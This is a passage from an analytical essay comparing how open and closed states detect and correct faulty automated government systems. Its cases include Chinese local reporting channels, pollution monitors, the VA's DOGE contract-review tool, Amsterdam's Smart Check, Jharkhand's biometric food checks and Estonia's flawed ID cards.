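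The study is good evidence that democracies build systems with dangerous features. It is much weaker evidence on whether regime type affects correction, because the researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left features that might prevent it for later work. The six systems also differ too much in purpose for their success rates to be compared. Still, the only confirmed shutdown was in Amsterdam, which had published its pilot results, while Xinjiang's remain secret. Open states have secrecy too. Bernard reports that the researchers found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's cameras, partly because of leaks and partly because private companies keep their designs confidential.

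### What the rulers count as an error

The police in Los Angeles, Chicago and Baden-Württemberg wanted less crime, so they too had reason to want forecasting software that worked. They could still ignore evidence for years that their software achieved little.

Xinjiang's platform is harder to judge because its success depends on its purpose. It seems very bad at finding terrorists, who are so rare that nearly all of the 24,412 people flagged in one week must have been false positives. But it may work very well for controlling a population, because a false flag frightens the neighbours about as much as a correct one. If control is the aim, telling the leadership how many innocent people the platform flags won't persuade it to stop. The leadership would still want to hear about broken cameras and officials who skip their visits, and could use that feedback to make the repression more efficient.

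Moscow's Sfera raises the same problem. The city introduced it as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. A passenger might call this misuse, but the police presumably think the system works.

Governments in open states also tolerate harm that they don't regard as an error, as the Dutch and Australian welfare cases showed. Unlike in closed states, though, someone else can overrule them. Dutch ministers considered SyRI a legitimate tool against fraud, but a court decided otherwise. In Amsterdam, tests showed that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and the city eventually abandoned it. Officials there saw unequal treatment by origin as a fault, whereas the police in Xinjiang use software designed to single out Uyghurs.

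## Whether closed states can build substitutes for a free press and courts

China has complaint hotlines, petition offices, inspection teams, policy trials and sensor networks, largely because its leaders know that local officials hide bad news. If these tools can substitute for reporters and judges, a government could adopt AI by command, silence outside critics and still find out when its software is wrong.

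Most of the good evidence on this comes from China, where hundreds of city governments receive the same central orders, so researchers can compare how they respond. China's bureaucracy is unusually capable, so a tool that works there may not work in a weaker closed state. The main studies cover corruption, pollution, mining accidents and economic growth, not automated decision systems, so applying them to software takes some inference.

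China has five levels of government, and the leaders at each level control the careers of those one level down. Pan and Chen (2018) argue in *Concealing Corruption* that this makes an official want to learn about his subordinates' misconduct before it becomes a scandal that damages him, and to hide his own misconduct from his superiors. Because information travels up one level at a time, he often has the chance to hide it.

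### What one prefecture kept from its superiors

In December 2014, somebody leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. The department's job included summarising online complaints in reports. It sent some reports up to the province and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what the department knew with what it passed on.

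They worked through 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014 and found 643 reports, which described 3,423 complaints. Their main comparison covers January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. After they removed duplicates, 1,412 complaints remained.

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
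| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Counties without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those that accused no official | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county counted as tied if at least two of the prefecture's top leaders had been born or had worked there. The department told the province that people in one county were accusing a police station chief of torturing suspects. It did not pass on a complaint from another county that about ten city enforcement officers had beaten people outside an official conference on petitions and social stability.

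Pan and Chen checked whether the department was simply passing on the most important or reliable complaints. After they controlled for a complaint's subject, tone, basis in personal experience and other factors, complaints accusing the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed upward than other complaints.

The department did not have to lie to do this. Accusations against the prefecture made up 5.5 per cent of the complaints it collected and 2.9 per cent of those it sent. A provincial official who read 50 complaints from the reports would find one or two such accusations, while a representative selection would have contained about three. Few readers would notice the difference, and the department could say it had reported regularly, as its rules required.

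Complaints that affected more than one household were also much less likely to go up than complaints from individuals. That is discouraging for anyone who expects complaints to expose faulty software, which usually harms many households at once. (The comparison is a little fragile, because only about 5 per cent of the complaints were individual ones.)

The province could have found most of the hidden complaints itself. About 84 per cent of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, but provincial officials apparently weren't searching those sites. Searching took a lot of work at the time; Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of relevant Weibo posts would take 2,080 hours, about a year's work for one person. A language model could now do most of that work cheaply, so a province could compare every public complaint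 with what its prefectures had reported. This may be the best reason to think AI could improve feedback in a closed state, though it depends on the province wanting to know and on people still daring to post.

The study covers one prefecture and one way of sending information. Provincial leaders may have heard about some of the accusations by phone or from the petitions office. Nobody can be certain the emails are genuine, although the archive is so large and complicated that forgery seems very unlikely. But the prefecture doesn't look unusual. Its leaders had more to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors did, and the same was true in 45 of the 54 prefectures Pan and Chen sampled.

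### Newspapers that report on other people's officials

A central government can use newspapers to monitor local officials by letting them expose those officials' failings while forbidding criticism of the leadership. But local officials control the local papers.

Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, collected newspaper articles about China's national anti-corruption campaign, along with internet searches and social media comments that show what readers cared about. Readers were more interested in scandals involving senior officials from their own province, but local papers gave these scandals less coverage and less prominence. The papers held back more when the official was well connected, and when they didn't depend on advertising and so had less to lose by ignoring what readers wanted. They did this even though the national leadership was running the campaign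 and presumably wanted people to hear about it.

Newspapers based outside a province seem to be more useful than local ones. Leo Yang, in *Outside the Magistrate's Shadow* (2026), linked 1,528 fatal coal mine accidents between 2003 and 2012 to 11,190 news articles and to the careers of 967 prefecture party secretaries, the top local officials. Secretaries' careers suffered when media based outside the province covered an accident, mainly because they were less likely to be promoted. Local coverage had no detectable negative effect. Outside media may have picked the worst accidents, so some of the penalty may be for the accident itself rather than the publicity. But it makes sense that superiors learn little from a local story that the secretary could have stopped.

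Even this kind of exposure is selective. *Do winners spread more words?* (Hong and Yang, 2022) studied national and local newspapers from 2000 to 2014 and found that competition between political factions shaped which corruption investigations local media covered. Strong factions used the coverage against weaker ones. An official with powerful friends could therefore keep a bad system running longer than an official without them.

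The leadership can also withdraw its permission. The China Story's *China's Defiant Local Newspapers* describes how the newspaper *Southern Weekend* exposed the spread of AIDS, and a subsidiary of the *People's Daily* then condemned local officials for playing down the danger. For the first four days after an earthquake destroyed many schools in Sichuan in 2008, newspapers asked why the buildings had been so weak. Then their reports of corruption began to worry higher officials, who restricted their coverage.

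Since then, Xi Jinping has tightened control of the press while disciplining more than two million officials. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, argues that the tighter controls have given local officials back the power to decide what gets exposed. If so, the channel Leo Yang studied worked better in 2012 than it does now.

### Taking the data out of local hands

The party also tries to collect information without relying on dishonest subordinates. Gao (2016), in *Bypass the Lying Mouths*, describes strategies that give the authorities direct access to raw data, so that officials with a reason to distort it never handle it. According to Pan and Chen, the central government has also made surprise visits to local governments and created apps through which people can report corruption directly to it. Gao argues that such strategies have made the state better at gathering local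 information, though they can't guarantee the quality of every kind of data.

Air pollution monitoring is the clearest success. Beijing suspected that local officials were tampering with pollution readings, so it brought in monitors that recorded and sent the readings automatically. Cities made the change on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used those dates to make 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. Changing the equipment doesn't change the actual pollution, so a jump that appears repeatedly on different changeover dates must come from the measurement.

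After monitoring was automated, reported levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new readings are correct, cities had been hiding about a quarter of their pollution. Greenstone and colleagues also found that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where accurate figures would have been most useful. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had kept some of them from protecting themselves.

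Some cheating continues even with better sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked a monitor's air intake with cotton yarn to lower its readings. But the authorities caught and prosecuted them, and sabotaging a machine is riskier than writing down a smaller number.

Detecting bad decisions automatically would be much harder than measuring air pollution, which a monitor can do without relying on anyone's opinion. No instrument can detect that a widow should have received a pension. The nearest equivalent is an audit of randomly chosen cases, which could work in a closed state as long as nobody has falsified the documents and the central government accepts the findings.

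National growth figures can be overstated when the central government itself wants a better number. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with satellite images of their lights at night, which governments can't easily fake. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. The same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after Martinez allows for differences in their economies. The estimated overstatement is about 35 per cent, so an autocracy that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent. If it did that for 20 years, its economy would look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

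In an early version of the paper, Martinez found that the gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and before elections. That makes innocent explanations, such as autocracies using less lighting, less convincing.

A ruler might publish false figures and keep accurate ones private. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's growth figures were unreliable and reportedly watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. So the study is good evidence that autocracies mislead the public, but weaker evidence that their leaders are misled. Whether leaders have accurate figures may matter little to people harmed by a faulty system, since they can't use figures the government keeps private.

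### An outside group the centre tolerates

Some outside monitoring survives in China because it helps the central government. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non‐Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, tested this with a Beijing organisation, the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs. The central government had ordered cities to publish information about how they managed pollution, and many did so poorly. The institute publicly rated cities' compliance, and the researchers chose at random which cities it would rate. Any later difference between rated and unrated cities should therefore come from the rating and not from, say, some cities having more committed mayors.

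Anderson and colleagues found that the rated cities complied significantly better after one year. The improvement continued into a second year, while the institute kept rating them. This is strong evidence that criticism from outside the government can change what local officials do, even when they face no voters.

Reducing pollution is harder than publishing information about it, but a later study reached a similar conclusion about actual water quality. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* summarises this research, by Buntaine, Bing Zhang and Patrick Hunnicutt, on a central programme to clean up "black and smelly" rivers. The study found that non-governmental groups helped to clean badly polluted waterways by sharing their monitoring results with local governments.

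Both projects came with an important condition. Anderson and colleagues write that such groups can play this role only as long as they don't increase public discontent. A group that rates cities on how well they carry out a central order helps the central government. Its position would be very different if it published a rating of the order itself or organised the people the order had hurt.

### Trials that flatter the policy

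China also tests many policies in a few places before extending them nationwide. Defenders of top-down adoption can reasonably argue that Australia could have benefited from this practice with Robodebt, whose pilot results were never properly considered.

Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined 633 of these trials, which central ministries and commissions had started since 1980, in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). More than 80 per cent took place in richer-than-average areas. Local leaders who wanted promotion also put extra money and effort into making the trials succeed, and other areas didn't match that effort when the policy reached them.

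Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully correct for either problem, so the trials distorted the national policies that came out of them. Correcting for them would have meant expecting worse results elsewhere when a trial had run in rich cities under ambitious mayors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program for checking benefit claims gets 3 per cent of cases wrong in rich cities, where records are complete, and 15 per cent wrong in poor ones. If four-fifths of the trial cases come from rich cities, the trial will show an error rate of 5.4 per cent. If the national caseload is half rich and half poor, the true rate will be 9 per cent, even before the extra effort disappears. A ministry could avoid most of this error without a free press by choosing its trial sites by lottery, but it would have to give up some control over how good the results looked.

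These trials are still better than no trials. They can catch a policy so bad that it fails even in a rich city with an eager mayor. The central government may also learn what a policy needs to succeed if it asks how much the successful places spent.

### What petitions and courts can repair

Sensors and ratings help with detection, and sometimes with reversal, but they don't compensate anyone who was harmed. Chinese citizens who want redress can petition the government or, since 1990, sue it under the Administrative Litigation Law. Chinese courts can cancel an official's decision about an individual, such as a fine or a refused licence, but they can't strike down a national regulation. Dutch judges did roughly that when they ruled against SyRI.

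Local governments in China have traditionally paid for local courts and influenced the appointment of their judges. In 2014, the party began moving control of court funding and appointments to the provincial level, so that judges would be less afraid of the officials they were judging. This is the same remedy as the automatic monitors. It should help someone whose city has broken a national rule, but not someone who objects to the rule itself. The party has firmly rejected the idea that courts should be independent of it.

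### Does it matter whose fault it is?

These results suggest that substitutes work when the centre wants the truth and the fault is local, and fail when the fault is the centre's own. The air monitors and public ratings fit the first pattern, and the treatment of the Sichuan reporters fits the second. So does the Soviet census of 1937, which counted millions fewer people than Stalin had claimed. The centre controlled the census and the count was accurate, but the state suppressed the results and executed the officials in charge.

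But the rule doesn't explain the leaked emails. The faults were local, and the province had asked for the reports, yet most accusations against the prefecture didn't reach the province. Who controlled each channel seems to matter more than where the fault lay.

| Channel | Who could be blamed | Who controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on online complaints | The prefecture | The prefecture | 78% of accusations withheld |
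| Local newspapers | Officials in the same province | Those officials | Scandals underreported |
| Newspapers from other provinces | Prefecture party secretaries | Officials elsewhere | Careers suffered |
| Automatic air monitors | City officials | The central government | Reported pollution rose 35% |
| Public ratings of cities | City officials | A group the centre tolerated | Compliance rose |
| National growth figures in autocracies | The national government | The national government | Growth overstated by about 35% |

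A channel for reporting faults works badly when the people it could embarrass control it. The central government can fix this for local faults by taking control of the channel itself. But nobody ranks above the central government to do the same for its own faults, so only someone outside the government can control the channel for those.

Agencies in open states can also control what their overseers see. The Australian departments that ran Robodebt did this with the ombudsman, who cleared the scheme. The difference from closed states is that the departments didn't control the Federal Court.

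There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, outsiders often judge whether a government wants the truth by whether it acts on it, which makes the rule true by definition. With air pollution there is some separate evidence, because the government had declared a "war on pollution" and paid for the monitors before it could know what they would show. With the prefecture, it is unclear how much the province wanted to know. Second, researchers can study a city's failures with the centre's permission but can hardly run an experiment on the centre's own failures, so the evidence for the half of the rule about the centre consists of a few famous episodes, which may not be typical.

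Outside pressure may have helped persuade the Chinese government to seek honest air readings. From 2008, the American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings from its own monitor, which often showed much worse air than officials described. Many residents followed these readings, and by the winter of 2011 they were complaining loudly online. If this pressure helped change the government's mind, then the best example of a substitute for outside critics depended partly on an outside critic. Economic development and the leaders' concern for their own health may also have mattered, and the studies of the monitors can't separate these causes.

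A closed government can also reverse a mistaken policy without any of these tools, as China did when it gave up zero-COVID after mass protests, but street protest is a slow and damaging way to get feedback.

### AI in Chinese local government

Chinese local governments began rapidly adopting language models in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that anyone could run. In February, Futian, a central district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI digital employees" for 240 kinds of task, including handling documents and public services. In August, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan. The plan's target is for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential use across the economy and society by 2027. This is top-down adoption with a deadline, but because the target is national, each city has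 some freedom over what to buy.

The official claims are mostly about speed and clerical accuracy. Futian's government said that its software corrected the format of documents with more than 95 per cent accuracy and cut the time for reviewing them by 90 per cent. Both figures may be accurate and useful to staff, but they don't measure how often the software misleads residents about benefits. They also come from the district that launched the software. Futian is one of the richest urban districts in China, with good records and plenty of technical staff. Wang and Yang found that trials in such places give overly favourable results, so a poor inland county that copies Futian should expect worse ones.

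There is much less independent evidence. Researchers could at least interview Health Code users about unexplained red codes, but there seems to be no published independent measurement of how often the language models that offices adopted in 2025 and 2026 get residents' cases wrong. Researchers could fill part of this gap without anybody's permission by asking public government chatbots a few hundred questions that the regulations clearly answer. They couldn't test the software that officials use internally, which probably matters more because residents may never learn that it helped decide their cases.

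The central government seems to want some accurate information about how local governments use AI. In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines for language models in government. The guidelines say that models should assist officials rather than replace them, and that offices should guard against the false statements that models sometimes generate. They also warn against "digital formalism", which means adopting technology for show. Futian had already required each digital employee to have a human "guardian" who is responsible for it. These rules are reasonable, and Beijing has the power to enforce them on cities.

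If control of the reporting channel is what matters, Beijing should be fairly good at learning that a county wasted money on a chatbot nobody uses. The fault is local, the central government has said it dislikes such waste, and inspectors can check usage records without relying on the county. Beijing should be worse at learning that a city's model gives wrong answers about pensions if residents can complain only to a hotline the city runs. It should be worst at learning that "AI Plus" itself is pushing offices to adopt software too soon, because every official who could report this is responsible for meeting the target.

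The October guidelines may also move some faults from the first group to the last. Under them, counties and lower offices should generally reuse models and computing power from higher levels of government instead of building their own. This saves money and makes small errors easier to spot. But when a shared model is wrong, the fault lies with the city or province that supplied it. A county clerk who reports the error is criticising the superiors who decide on promotions in the county, and those superiors have the same reason as the propaganda department to stop the complaint from going further.

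## Whether speed or regime matters more: fast and slow rollouts compared

If speed does harm by itself, open states that rush should do worse than open states that move slowly. Comparing them holds regime roughly constant. The best recent example of a rush comes from the United States in 2025, the year it stopped counting as a liberal democracy.

### A contract-cutting tool written in two days

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to about nine million veterans, had at least 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool to review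 the contracts on his second day, according to the news organisation ProPublica. He said nobody could have reviewed so many contracts by hand in the time allowed.

The tool ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract basic details, such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. Each time, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica, which obtained the code and showed it to experts, reports that other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department was already paying for.

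The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries would total $37.4 billion, more than half of the roughly $67 billion total value of the department's contracts, so anyone who added up the column would have seen that something was wrong. The correct values were also available in public databases.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Its instructions exempted "direct patient care" but didn't explain what a hospital needs to provide it, so the model flagged several contracts for internet service. It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had failed to extract any details about that contract and treated the work as administrative.

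Lavingia and his colleagues revised the instructions after seeing early results, but ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Feedback like this makes the list of flagged contracts longer with every revision. Dutch politicians had a similar effect when they heard about missed fraud and pushed the tax office towards more false accusations.

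### Did people check the results?

Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend following his code's output blindly, that staff later corrected the wrong values, and that no contract was cancelled "without human review". The department also said its own experts had reviewed every decision.

How well a review works depends on how much time and authority the reviewers have. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on 21 February, officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions to review, get approved and report back on in less than 11 hours. That is about 95 an hour, though many officials shared the work. Some offices didn't finish, and one director later told the department's inspector general that senior advisers and DOGE representatives had ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An internal email told staff to justify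 keeping a contract in 255 characters or fewer.

These limits came before Lavingia's tool, so they don't show how carefully anyone reviewed its list. But they do cast doubt on the VA's March 2025 claim that its experts had been able to stop any cancellation that would hurt veterans. Records from February show that leaders cancelled contracts despite staff objections that the contracts paid for vital work.

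The correction was remarkably quick. Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine report in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* that Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, announced nearly $2 billion of cancellations at 11:38 a.m. on 25 February. Within two hours, the department's acting head of health care emailed senior officials to identify more than 100 cuts that could badly damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, and asked them to reconsider. At 7:17 the next morning, less than 20 hours after the announcement, a contracting official told staff to halt all terminations in progress. Veterans soon confronted members of Congress, and some Republicans publicly urged caution.

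By the time Lavingia arrived, the department was treating DOGE's lists more as suggestions than as orders. He said he had identified more than 4,000 possible cuts and that nobody seemed to listen. By June, ProPublica had found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That is about 1 per cent of the flagged contracts, but the true share could be higher because the department wouldn't say what it had cancelled. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, since DOGE was already proposing cuts before the tool existed.

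Lavingia seems to be right that people stopped most of his tool's mistakes, but they did so partly because the February cuts had already gone badly. If the tool had produced its list a month earlier, the reviewers might have had only 11 hours, and one sentence per contract.

### What inspectors, Congress and the courts did

The public learned about the list on 6 June 2025, eleven weeks after Lavingia wrote the tool. The reporting began when a source contacted a reporter and passed on internal documents, and later the code on a memory card, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Employees who spoke to ProPublica asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. Lavingia had put a version of the code online in March with Musk's approval, and he lost his position after giving an interview.

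A week after the story, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025), includes questions about what instructions Lavingia had received, who had approved his code and which of the contracts he identified had been cancelled. Blumenthal's staff had counted more than 650 terminated contracts in public databases, while the department's own list had about 445 and contained many errors. ProPublica reported that at a forum that month, a contractor whose job had been to fix faults between the department's computer systems said some veterans could be locked out of their benefits permanently. The department denied that the cancellations would harm veterans. In January 2026, King was still asking for a complete list, according to *King Continues to Seek Answers on VA’s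 Canceled Contracts* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026).

The inspector general reported in September 2026, 15 months after the request. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that, of the 2,210 contract actions reviewed, the department had terminated 435 and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. The 435 were worth about $1.1 billion, but the department had initially reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). A list sent to Congress gave the value of one $74 million contract as more than $21 billion. That error came from a faulty dashboard and from officials who didn't understand contracting terms, so haste produced absurd values even without a language model.

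Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, adds that the department generally followed the rules for ending contracts. The inspector general made no recommendations, and the findings that Bureaucracy Times describes don't deal with the AI tool, although the senators had asked about it at length. The inspector general didn't audit the corrected list that the department had sent Congress in April 2026.

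Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found a similar problem elsewhere in DOGE's accounts. In August 2026, it reported that a military health contract DOGE listed as a $1.76 billion saving had never been terminated. The claim was still on DOGE's website, according to Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026).

The closest court ruling concerns another agency. DOGE staff admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to search for humanities grants related to diversity, and the government then cancelled more than $100 million of grants. In May 2026, 13 months after the cancellation notices went out, a federal judge permanently blocked the cancellations (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*). She held that they were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's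 DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Like the Dutch judges in the SyRI case, she could stop the government without measuring how often the software was wrong.

The VA also provides the most direct evidence that rapid adoption can leave a government without feedback. Its inspector general found that it gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper safeguards while following the administration's push to reduce oversight, according to FedScoop. In an earlier, preliminary report, the inspector general had warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. Without one, a nurse might correct a record in which a chatbot had invented part of a patient's history, but nobody would be counting such errors across 170 hospitals.

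### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), which scored welfare applications to select which ones to investigate. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the project in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and past benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. It consulted a council that represented benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

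Leaving out nationality doesn't prevent bias, because other characteristics can be related to it. The city therefore tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 Dutch and 500 foreign applicants all filled in their forms correctly. If the model flagged 100 of the Dutch applicants and 80 of the foreign ones, it would wrongly flag 10 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. The real test also found a bias against non-Dutch applicants, so the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data, and the gap shrank.

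In 2023, the city tested the corrected model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model was biased against Dutch people and women, wrongly flagging them more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without being better at finding the ones worth investigating. The city dropped it that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

The correction had worked on past cases but failed on new ones, which more testing on old files would not have revealed. The pilot was too small to measure bias precisely, because only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged and the city had to split those by group. But the model wasn't clearly better than the caseworkers, which it had to be to justify using it.

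A slow rollout helps only if bad results can still stop it. Like Amsterdam's smaller pilot, Robodebt's pilot of 2,600 people revealed a serious fault. The difference was that Amsterdam's politicians saw the results, and no savings in a national budget depended on ignoring them.

### Britain's welfare department

In January 2025, Robert Booth reported in *The Guardian* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had also dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes before general use, including tools to help job centre staff and to speed up disability payments. An official said the work had involved "frustrations and false starts". These cancellations cost money but spared claimants from unreliable software. In November 2026, the department described a limited live test, which limits how many people a fault can affect but still requires someone to check the outcomes.

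The same department shows why a pilot isn't enough. It used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims for review, and a pilot had suggested that 64 per cent of the flagged claims would be wrong. According to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and published by *The Guardian* in June 2024, the real share was about 37 per cent or lower in each of the next three years. More than 200,000 people whose claims were correct had to go through a review. Some false positives are unavoidable in any such system, but the department kept using this one at scale long after its results were much worse than the pilot's.

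### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Aadhaar is India's national identity number, linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. In 2016, the state of Jharkhand began requiring people to confirm their identity through Aadhaar, usually with a fingerprint, when they collected subsidised food. The aim was to stop shopkeepers from recording sales to people who had never come and then selling that grain themselves.

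Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). The government let them randomly choose which of 132 sub-districts, with 15 million beneficiaries in total, got the new identity verification requirement early. By itself, the requirement did not reduce the amount of food that went missing. Collecting food became slightly more costly for the average household, and households that hadn't previously registered an Aadhaar number lost about 10 per cent of their benefits.

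In July 2017, the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. Suppose a shop gets 100 sacks a month and records that it handed out 80. The state assumes the shop still has the other 20 and sends only 80 next month. If the shopkeeper has already sold those 20, he can pass the shortage on to his customers. Muralidharan and colleagues found that theft fell sharply during this period, but that households also received significantly less food. The state introduced the deductions everywhere, so the evidence for their effect is weaker than that from the randomized trial. The deductions were unpopular, and the state suspended them later that year.

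This case makes it unusually easy to separate the effects of speed from those of the technology. The same three economists had studied biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, in *Building State Capacity* (2016). There, payments from a public work programme became faster and less of the money went missing, with no sign that people lost access. A major difference was that Andhra Pradesh continued to pay many people who had no card, while Jharkhand made the biometric check a condition of getting food. Such a fallback protects people from errors the government hasn't found yet, so it can make even a fairly quick rollout much safer.

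The Jharkhand trial also shows that good feedback can come late. The economists published their results more than two years after the deductions began. Poor households had noticed at once that they were getting less grain, but nobody could tell from individual complaints how much of the shortage came from theft and how much from the new rules.

### Estonia's faulty identity cards

Estonians have used electronic identity cards since 2002 to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online. Each card contains a secret key made from two very large prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The card's public key includes their product:

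N = p × q

N can be public because working out its prime factors, *p* and *q*, should take longer than anyone can wait. But software on a chip made by the German company Infineon chose its primes from a small family with a regular structure, so an attacker had far fewer possibilities to search. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic estimated that breaking one key of the size Estonia used would take at most about 140 years on a single processor. Someone who rented thousands of processors could do it in days, for tens of thousands of dollars. That cost was too high for stealing ordinary people's identities, but it could be worth paying to impersonate a minister.

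The researchers told Estonia about the flaw on 30 August 2017, and the government told the public on 5 September. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards. The authorities closed the public database of keys and prepared an update that people could install from home. On the night of 3 November, about nine weeks after the warning, they suspended the certificates of all cards that still had the flaw. Nobody is known to have misused it.

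Estonia's response is good evidence that central control can speed up correction, because one authority could suspend every faulty card at once. But that authority had been issuing cards with the faulty chip since October 2014 without finding the fault itself, and the cards' owners couldn't have noticed it. The state depended on foreign academics who were free to study its cards and had reason to expect thanks rather than arrest.

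The government was also in a much easier position than Australian ministers were with Robodebt. A supplier had made the mistake, withdrawing the certificates didn't reduce any savings the treasury had planned, and the people at risk included judges, business owners and the ministers themselves. Many users could sign in with a mobile phone in the meantime. The cards were used to confirm identities, not to decide who qualified for a benefit, so the government had no backlog of wrong decisions to reopen.

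### The cases on one grid

In the grid below, adoption counts as fast if a system reaches its full caseload before anyone has checked its early outcomes. Britain, South Africa and the United States count as open because their elections, reporters and courts could all challenge the government.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Robodebt, MiDAS, the Dutch childcare model, South Africa's grant checks, Britain's exam grades, the US contracts tool | Smart Check, the dropped British prototypes, Baden-Württemberg's burglary software, Estonia's identity card |
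| **In between** | Jharkhand's grain deductions | Jharkhand's staged fingerprint checks |
| **Closed** | China's Health Code, Xinjiang's police platform | No well-documented decision system |

Some of these placements are debatable. Officials piloted Robodebt but ignored the results, which is equivalent to not checking. Los Angeles rolled out its LASER policing programme over seven years without establishing that it worked, so duration alone would misclassify it. Estonia introduced its cards gradually but gave the faulty chip to everyone who got a new card. V-Dem's latest report classifies India as an electoral autocracy, though Indian courts and the press could still challenge the food checks.

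The fast rollouts under open regimes differed widely in how long it took to stop them. The VA halted its February cancellations in less than a day, and Britain withdrew its exam grades in four days. MiDAS took 22 months to stop, and Robodebt took 52. Neither speed nor regime can explain this range, since both are roughly the same in all four cases.

The power of the people harmed explains much more of it. Both American parties court veterans, and British students had parents who voted and a shared deadline for university places. Robodebt's victims were people on benefits whom ministers had publicly accused of cheating. It also matters how hard it is to switch the system off. An email can halt a cancellation that is still in progress, and teachers' assessments could replace the exam algorithm, but ending Robodebt meant giving up billions in expected savings.

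Speed has a clearer effect on the number of people harmed before anyone can object. Smart Check scored about 1,600 applications before Amsterdam dropped it, while Robodebt claimed false debts from about 433,000 people. Part of this gap is the difference in size between a city and a country, but Australia could have stopped at 2,600 people if it had acted on its pilot.

The slow cases probably also make slow rollouts look better than they are. Agencies that test carefully tend to have better staff and less to lose from a bad result, and governments weren't randomly assigned to fast or slow rollouts. Several of the slow systems are on the list because someone dropped them after a trial. A system that passed a long trial and then failed without public notice would be harder to find, and Britain's housing benefit algorithm is close to being an example. Oregon dropped its child-welfare tool only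 after a news story, despite four years of piloting.

The closed row contains far less evidence, and almost none of it can be measured. The student in Tianjin got his red health code fixed within a day, sooner than almost anyone with a false debt in Australia, but one case can't be compared with a rate. Xinjiang's platform is even less useful for comparison, because its operators may not regard a false flag as an error. The Emirates' AI agents would belong in one of the two closed cells, but it's too early to know which.

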